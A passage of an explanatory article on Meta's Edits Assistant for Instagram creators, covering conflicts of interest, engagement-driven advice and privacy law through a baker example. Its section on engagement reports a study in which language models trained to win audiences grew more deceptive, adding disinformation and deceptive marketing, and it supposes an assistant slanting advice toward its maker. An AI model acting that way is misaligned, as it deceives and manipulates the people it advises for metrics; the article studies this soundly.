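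Meta also has a general AI agent, Muse. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram chief shares Muse tips for social media managers* that Adam Mosseri told the YouTuber Marina Mogilko in November that Muse can help find ideas and trends. A creator who outgrows the assistant can therefore move to another Meta product.

### Is there a conflict of interest?

Meta arguably has a conflict of interest in advising creators. It sells people's attention to advertisers, and creators make the videos that hold this attention, mostly without being on Meta's payroll. Meta also decides how many people see each video. Now that it advises creators on what to make, it has both a reason and a way to steer them toward what suits Meta.

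The revenue figures support the first step. The second needs a qualification, because Instagram already has plenty of videos. One more reel from the baker mostly takes views from other reels, so Meta gains little unless it is better or fresher than what people would have watched instead. Meta therefore has less reason than it first appears to advise people simply to post as much as possible.

Meta controls distribution, though its ranking system relies on predictions about each viewer, not a plan for each creator. Meta does sell some visibility. Advanced subscribers get a chance to appear in Facebook's feed, a bolder follow button there and help being found in search. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* raised the possibility that Meta might reduce other accounts' reach to push them into subscribing, but called this unclear, and no evidence has emerged that it does so. Meta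 has not suggested that following the assistant's advice affects a reel's ranking.

The last step is the weakest, because having a reason to slant advice doesn't prove that Meta does so. Meta also has good reasons to be honest, since creators who get bad advice will stop asking and can take their videos to YouTube or TikTok. Meta knows more than any outsider about what works on Instagram, so its advice could be the best available even though Meta has a stake in the outcome.

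The assistant's advice could favor Meta's interests without anyone at Meta intending it. If the Edits team judged new versions by how many reels people post in the week after a chat, a version that tells tired creators to rest would score badly. The team would then drop it, even though no one had decided to discourage rest. Meta hasn't disclosed how it measures the assistant's success.

The data could slant the advice too. All the inputs Meta has named come from Instagram. They don't show how long a reel took to make, what it earned or how the same video did on YouTube. An assistant with only this data will tend to judge a video's success by how it did on Instagram.

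### Where the baker and Meta want different things

The assistant's advice often serves viewers, the creator and Meta at once. If the loaf reel opens with ten seconds of a flour bag and the baker follows the assistant's suggestion to start with the dough, viewers waste less time, the baker reaches more people and Meta shows more ads. Clearer sound or a caption that names the flour also helps all three.

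Posting frequency is a harder case. Suppose the baker makes two reels a week, each taking three hours and getting 6,000 views. The assistant advises posting more, so the baker makes five a week, but they are a little worse and average 3,500 views.

| | Two reels a week | Five reels a week |
|---|---|---|
| Total views | 12,000 | 17,500 |
| Hours of work | 6 | 15 |
| Views per hour of work | 2,000 | 1,167 |

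The advice succeeded by the app's figures, which showed weekly views up 46%, but the baker worked two and a half times as long to get them. Meta gets five new reels to choose from and doesn't pay the baker for the extra nine hours. Instagram now recommends more posts that are less than a day old, so the advice might be correct about reach, but it could still be bad for the baker.

Over a longer period, burnout also hurts the baker more than it hurts Meta. If the baker gives up after four months, Meta loses a supplier, so it has some interest in creators who last. But viewers will find other people's bread videos, while the baker has only one account and can only do so much work.

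Meta has been fairly lenient about exclusivity, since creators can post their watermark-free videos on TikTok the same day. The more likely problem is what the assistant leaves out. If the baker's videos would do three times as well on YouTube, the assistant has no figures to show it, and Meta has little reason to supply them.

Meta's and the creator's interests differ most clearly when the creator wants to move followers elsewhere, such as to a newsletter or a shop. For example, one reel might get 3,000 views and sell 20 places in a $15 online class, earning $300, while another gets 12,000 views and sells none. An assistant with access only to Instagram statistics would rate the first reel lower and suggest making more like the second.

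Meta charges for some of these exits. Advanced subscribers can put clickable links in up to four Instagram reels a month, Expert subscribers in eight and Max subscribers in twelve. Everyone can still put a link in their profile, but viewers have to leave the reel and look for it. When the baker asks how to get more people to sign up for a class, an adviser with no stake in Instagram might suggest building an email list that no platform controls, but it is unclear whether Edits Assistant would.

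As of early December 2026, nobody has published a test of the assistant on such matters. Researchers could have American creators ask it whether to take two weeks off, whether to post a video on YouTube first, and how to move followers to a newsletter. They could give the same questions and statistics to several outside chatbots, then have experienced creators rate the answers without knowing where they came from. Each question would need many repetitions because language models vary their answers, so the assistant's daily limit would slow the test.

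The baker can try a small version of this by asking, "I'm worn out. Give me the best case for posting less, even if my views fall." One sensible answer wouldn't prove that the assistant is impartial, but if it keeps suggesting ways to post more, the baker has reason to get advice on workload from someone else.

### When engagement is the goal

Even a perfectly loyal adviser could cause trouble if it tried only to raise engagement, because people don't always value what they react to. Two studies from 2025 measured parts of this problem, though neither studied Edits Assistant or Instagram.

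Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited the ranking system of Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected posts from two versions of each person's timeline. Twitter's system picked the posts in one version, largely by predicting engagement. The other showed the newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated posts from both without being told which was which.

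| Political posts that expressed | Picked by Twitter's system | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostility toward the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the posts the system had picked, so ranking by engagement served them to some extent. But the political posts the system picked were angrier, and participants didn't like them better. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's views.

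The study has limited direct application to the baker. It covered mostly written posts on another platform, more than three years before the assistant's launch, and its clearest findings concern politics, which is usually more divisive than baking. But the same general mechanism could apply. If an exasperated reel titled "Stop ruining your sourdough" gets more comments than a calm one, an assistant that analyzes the baker's figures may recommend more reels in that tone, whether or not viewers enjoy them.

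In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou studied language models that learn to win an audience. The title refers to a competition in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up. El and Zou gave two fairly small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and writing social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote competing versions of a message, and another language model played the members of an audience and chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In one of their two methods, the models also learned from the audience's explanations of its choices.

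The training worked, but the models' honesty suffered. These are the study's headline results:

| Task | Gain from training | What increased alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

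This happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stick to the facts. In the social media task, a post might include a detail that wasn't in the news story because it made the post more gripping. Similarly, a script for the baker might promise a perfect loaf "every time" when the recipe works about four times in five.

The 188.6% increase means that disinformation nearly tripled, but a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9% would produce the same figure. The audience was simulated, and real people may notice or punish exaggeration more often. Another AI model judged which messages were deceptive and will have made some mistakes. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026, which may follow an instruction to stay truthful better.

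Meta has published nothing to indicate that it trains Edits Assistant on which of its suggestions get the most views. If it did, the study would be a serious warning. But creators could produce a milder form of the same effect themselves. Suppose the baker asks for ten hooks, posts a few, and tells the assistant to write more like the one that did best. After several rounds, the hooks will have drifted toward whatever stops people scrolling, which often includes exaggeration. The baker can counter this by giving the assistant the recipe's actual success rate and rejecting any hook that promises more.

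## What happens to the data the assistant reads?

A creator might tell the assistant sensitive things, such as a sponsor's secret product or a plan to leave Instagram, as well as harmless ones like a recipe's success rate. Meta hasn't published separate privacy rules for Edits Assistant. In the App Store listing for Edits, Instagram links to Meta's general terms and privacy policy. Instagram also discloses there that the app may collect location, contacts, search history and user content, among other data, and link them to the user's identity.

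The current version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026) dates from July 23, two months before the assistant launched. It has rules for "AI at Meta", which Meta has defined as its "collection of generative AI features and experiences", including creative tools. These rules most likely apply to the assistant, since it is a chat that writes hooks and scripts, but Meta hasn't confirmed this.

The policy treats the three kinds of data in the chat differently:

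| | Statistics | Comments | What the creator types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Viewers' behavior, recorded by Instagram | Other people | The creator |
| How long Meta keeps it | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Can it personalize posts and ads? | Yes, at least the viewers' actions behind the totals | Yes | Yes, in most regions |
| Can it help develop Meta's AI? | Not named in the policy's list | Yes, if public | Yes |
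| How to delete it | Delete the reel or account, though Meta may keep some data | The writer or the creator can delete a comment | Meta's general deletion tools; unclear for a single chat in Edits |

Meta keeps information for as long as it needs it to run its products, obey the law or protect its interests. It decides how long that is case by case, so the baker can't look up whether a chat from October will still exist next year. Deleting the chat wouldn't undo any training that had already used it.

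Instagram had the statistics before the assistant existed, so they seem the least worrying, but they can become part of a chat. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that the interactions Meta collects include the AI's responses as well as people's prompts, requests and feedback. If the assistant replies that 2% of the accounts reached saved the loaf reel, that figure is part of a response Meta could use to develop its AI.

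### Can a chat change the ads a creator sees?

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to choose posts, reels and ads for them. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups or ads for boots. A baker who asks for a script about proofing baskets might likewise see ads for baskets.

Users can adjust their ad preferences, but they can't opt out of the policy if they use Meta's AI, according to iAfrica's *Meta to use AI interactions for personalized ads content starting Dec 16*. Meta announced the change for "most regions" without listing the exceptions, but press reports at the time named the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Those exceptions don't cover the assistant's first users, who are all in the United States.

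Personalizing and training are separate uses of data, as eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* points out. To personalize ads, Meta's software might record that the baker is interested in baskets and pick a matching ad. In training, Meta uses many people's data to adjust the model, which can affect the answers everyone gets. The privacy policy allows Meta to use AI chats for both.

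Meta has promised not to show people ads based on conversations with Meta AI about their health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The promise is about Meta AI, the general chatbot, so it may not cover a chat in Edits. The excluded subjects also don't include money, so a creator who tells the assistant that sponsors have stopped contacting them could, in principle, start seeing ads for loans.

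Information from outside Meta's apps can also reach its AI. Gangwar reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026) that from July, Meta would use activity shared by other businesses to personalize feeds and AI chats. If the baker bought a mixer from a shop that shares such data, the purchase might affect an AI's answer. People can turn this personalization off, but Meta still collects the data. Meta hasn't said whether Edits Assistant uses this data.

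Privacy and civil-rights groups urged the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate the December policy, according to Briefly's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*.

### A sponsored reel that has to stay secret

Suppose a flour mill pays the baker $800 for a reel about a new rye flour that goes on sale on January 15. The contract forbids the baker from telling anyone about the flour before then. In December the baker types the mill's name, the date and the fee into the chat and asks for a hook.

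Meta's software has to process all of this to write the answer. Under the published terms, Meta can then keep it and use it to personalize what the baker sees, which could mean more reels about rye or an ad from a rival mill. The mill wouldn't learn why its ad reached the baker, because Meta matches ads to people without giving advertisers their chats. Under its policy, Meta may also use AI interactions in reports to businesses about their audiences. The policy describes these reports as aggregated, so one baker's message is unlikely to be recognizable in them.

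People might read the message too. Meta's AI terms allow it to review conversations and use human reviewers, according to a 2025 news report, *Facebook is asking to use Meta AI on photos*. Meta hasn't said how often people review chats in Edits, whether they see the account's name, or whether they work for Meta or another company. Its privacy policy allows it to share information with service providers.

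Other companies could also receive part of the request. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) explained that Meta may pass certain questions to partners such as search providers to get better answers. Meta hasn't said whether the assistant can search the web, but if it can, a question about the new flour might go to a search provider. Instagram's policy once promised not to give third parties identifying details, such as a username, unless the user had put them in the message. Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* found that Instagram removed that assurance in December 2025. The removal doesn't prove that Meta now shares usernames. The old wording wouldn't have covered the mill's name, since the baker typed it.

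Meta may also use the chat to develop its AI. In 2023 it said it trains its models to limit the chance of one person's private information appearing in answers to someone else. A model is unlikely to repeat a launch date that appeared once in its training data, and by the time Meta releases a new model, the flour will probably be on sale. The fee could stay sensitive for longer, because other brands might use it to bargain. Meta hasn't suggested that the assistant uses one creator's chats to advise another.

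The chat could come up in court as well. Meta's policy allows it to respond to legal requests, including those from people in civil lawsuits. If news of the flour leaked and the mill sued the baker, the mill's lawyers might ask Meta for the conversation.

The contract may forbid telling Meta at all, even if a leak is unlikely and nobody there reads the message. The baker should check the contract or ask the mill first.

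It's easier to leave the secret out of the prompt. "Write a hook for a reel about rye, for people who have only baked with wheat" should get an equally useful answer, since the hook doesn't depend on the mill's name, the date or the fee.

That still doesn't keep the whole project from Meta. The policy also covers material people provide through Meta's camera features, and projects saved to the cloud storage Meta sells for Edits are presumably on its servers. However, the policy lists two kinds of information from users for developing AI, public content and interactions with AI. An unpublished clip is neither unless the creator uses it in an AI feature.

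The Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua reported in *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta* that Meta's new commercial terms let it use content from websites linked to creators' business accounts. The first version allowed Meta to use this content for training. After criticism, Meta removed the reference to training, limited the use to advertising and business products, and moved the start date from October 30 to November 20, 2026. A baker who sells classes through a linked site may be subject to both these terms and the separate ones that cover chats.

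Creators' trust in the safeguards depends partly on Meta's record. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) described the company's recent emphasis on privacy in its AI products as a major shift for a business built on customer data. Two days later, *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026) responded by listing times people had accused Meta of misusing data.

### The people who wrote the comments

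The assistant reads comments on the baker's reels from people who, unlike the baker, didn't choose to use it. Hutchinson quotes Meta telling creators that the assistant uses "your comments", but other people wrote most of those comments.

Someone who writes "My sourdough always collapses, what am I doing wrong?" under a public reel probably expects the baker to read it. Using software to count how many people ask the same thing goes only slightly beyond that expectation, and Edits summarized comments before the assistant was added. Meta can also use public comments to develop its AI, whether or not the baker opens the chat. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?*, this applies to posts and comments by adults.

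The assistant makes a bigger difference when a creator asks about one person. If the baker types "This woman comments every day and says she's just lost her job. Would she buy a class?", the chat contains a claim about the woman. The policy covers information that "you or others" exchange with Meta's AI. The woman may never find out, and deleting her original comment wouldn't necessarily remove what the baker typed.

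According to its objection form, Meta doesn't train its AI on people's private messages with friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. If a follower sends the baker a private message about a family illness, the baker could end that protection by pasting it into the chat for help with a reply. The baker can instead ask for a kind reply to someone with a sick relative and leave out the message.

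### What would apply in the EU and the UK

Instagram has so far limited the assistant to the United States without giving a legal reason. European law can't be the whole explanation, because creators in Canada and Taiwan have to wait too.

If Meta brings the assistant to Europe, the main law on its use of personal data will be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in a similar form. It requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. According to BAA Atlas, Meta's basis for training AI on public posts and AI chats is "legitimate interests". This basis doesn't require advance consent, but the company must weigh its interests against people's rights, and people can object.

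Meta provides a form for objecting to the use of one's public posts and AI chats to train its AI. A baker in Berlin could use it, and so could a commenter. Meta hasn't offered users in the United States the same choice. Objecting to training wouldn't necessarily stop the assistant from reading a comment to answer a creator's question, since that is a different use.

Comments would raise a harder legal problem when they contain health information. Suppose someone writes, "I have coeliac disease, can I make this with rice flour?" The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so a company usually needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which might apply to this comment. That exception would be much harder to apply to "My daughter has coeliac disease", because the daughter didn't write it.

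People also have a right to know what companies do with their data, including data the companies got from someone else. Meta would have to tell commenters about the assistant in a way they could understand, and explain how long it keeps their data or how it decides when to delete it. It is unclear whether a general policy would be enough.

A creator who uses the assistant for business might share responsibility with Meta for commenters' data. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that a business running a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for the visitor data behind the page's statistics. But a court could treat a chat with the assistant differently from page statistics.

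The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, generally requires Meta to get a user's consent before combining personal data from Instagram with data from another of its services. If Edits counts as a separate service, this rule could matter a great deal, because the assistant uses Instagram data inside Edits.

European rules don't keep out all of Meta's AI products. In November 2026, Meta launched Muse, its general AI agent, in the UK. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had reminded Meta before the launch that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public would include people who comment on reels but never use the AI. Meta agreed to report to the regulator under a voluntary scheme as Muse develops.

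The statement doesn't cover Edits Assistant, and Muse can do far more than give advice about videos. But the regulator would probably ask similar questions about the assistant. According to the newsletter Somantix Ledger, Meta already has separate AI terms for the UK and for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The American rules on training and ads may not apply there, so a baker in London or Berlin should read the local terms when the assistant arrives.
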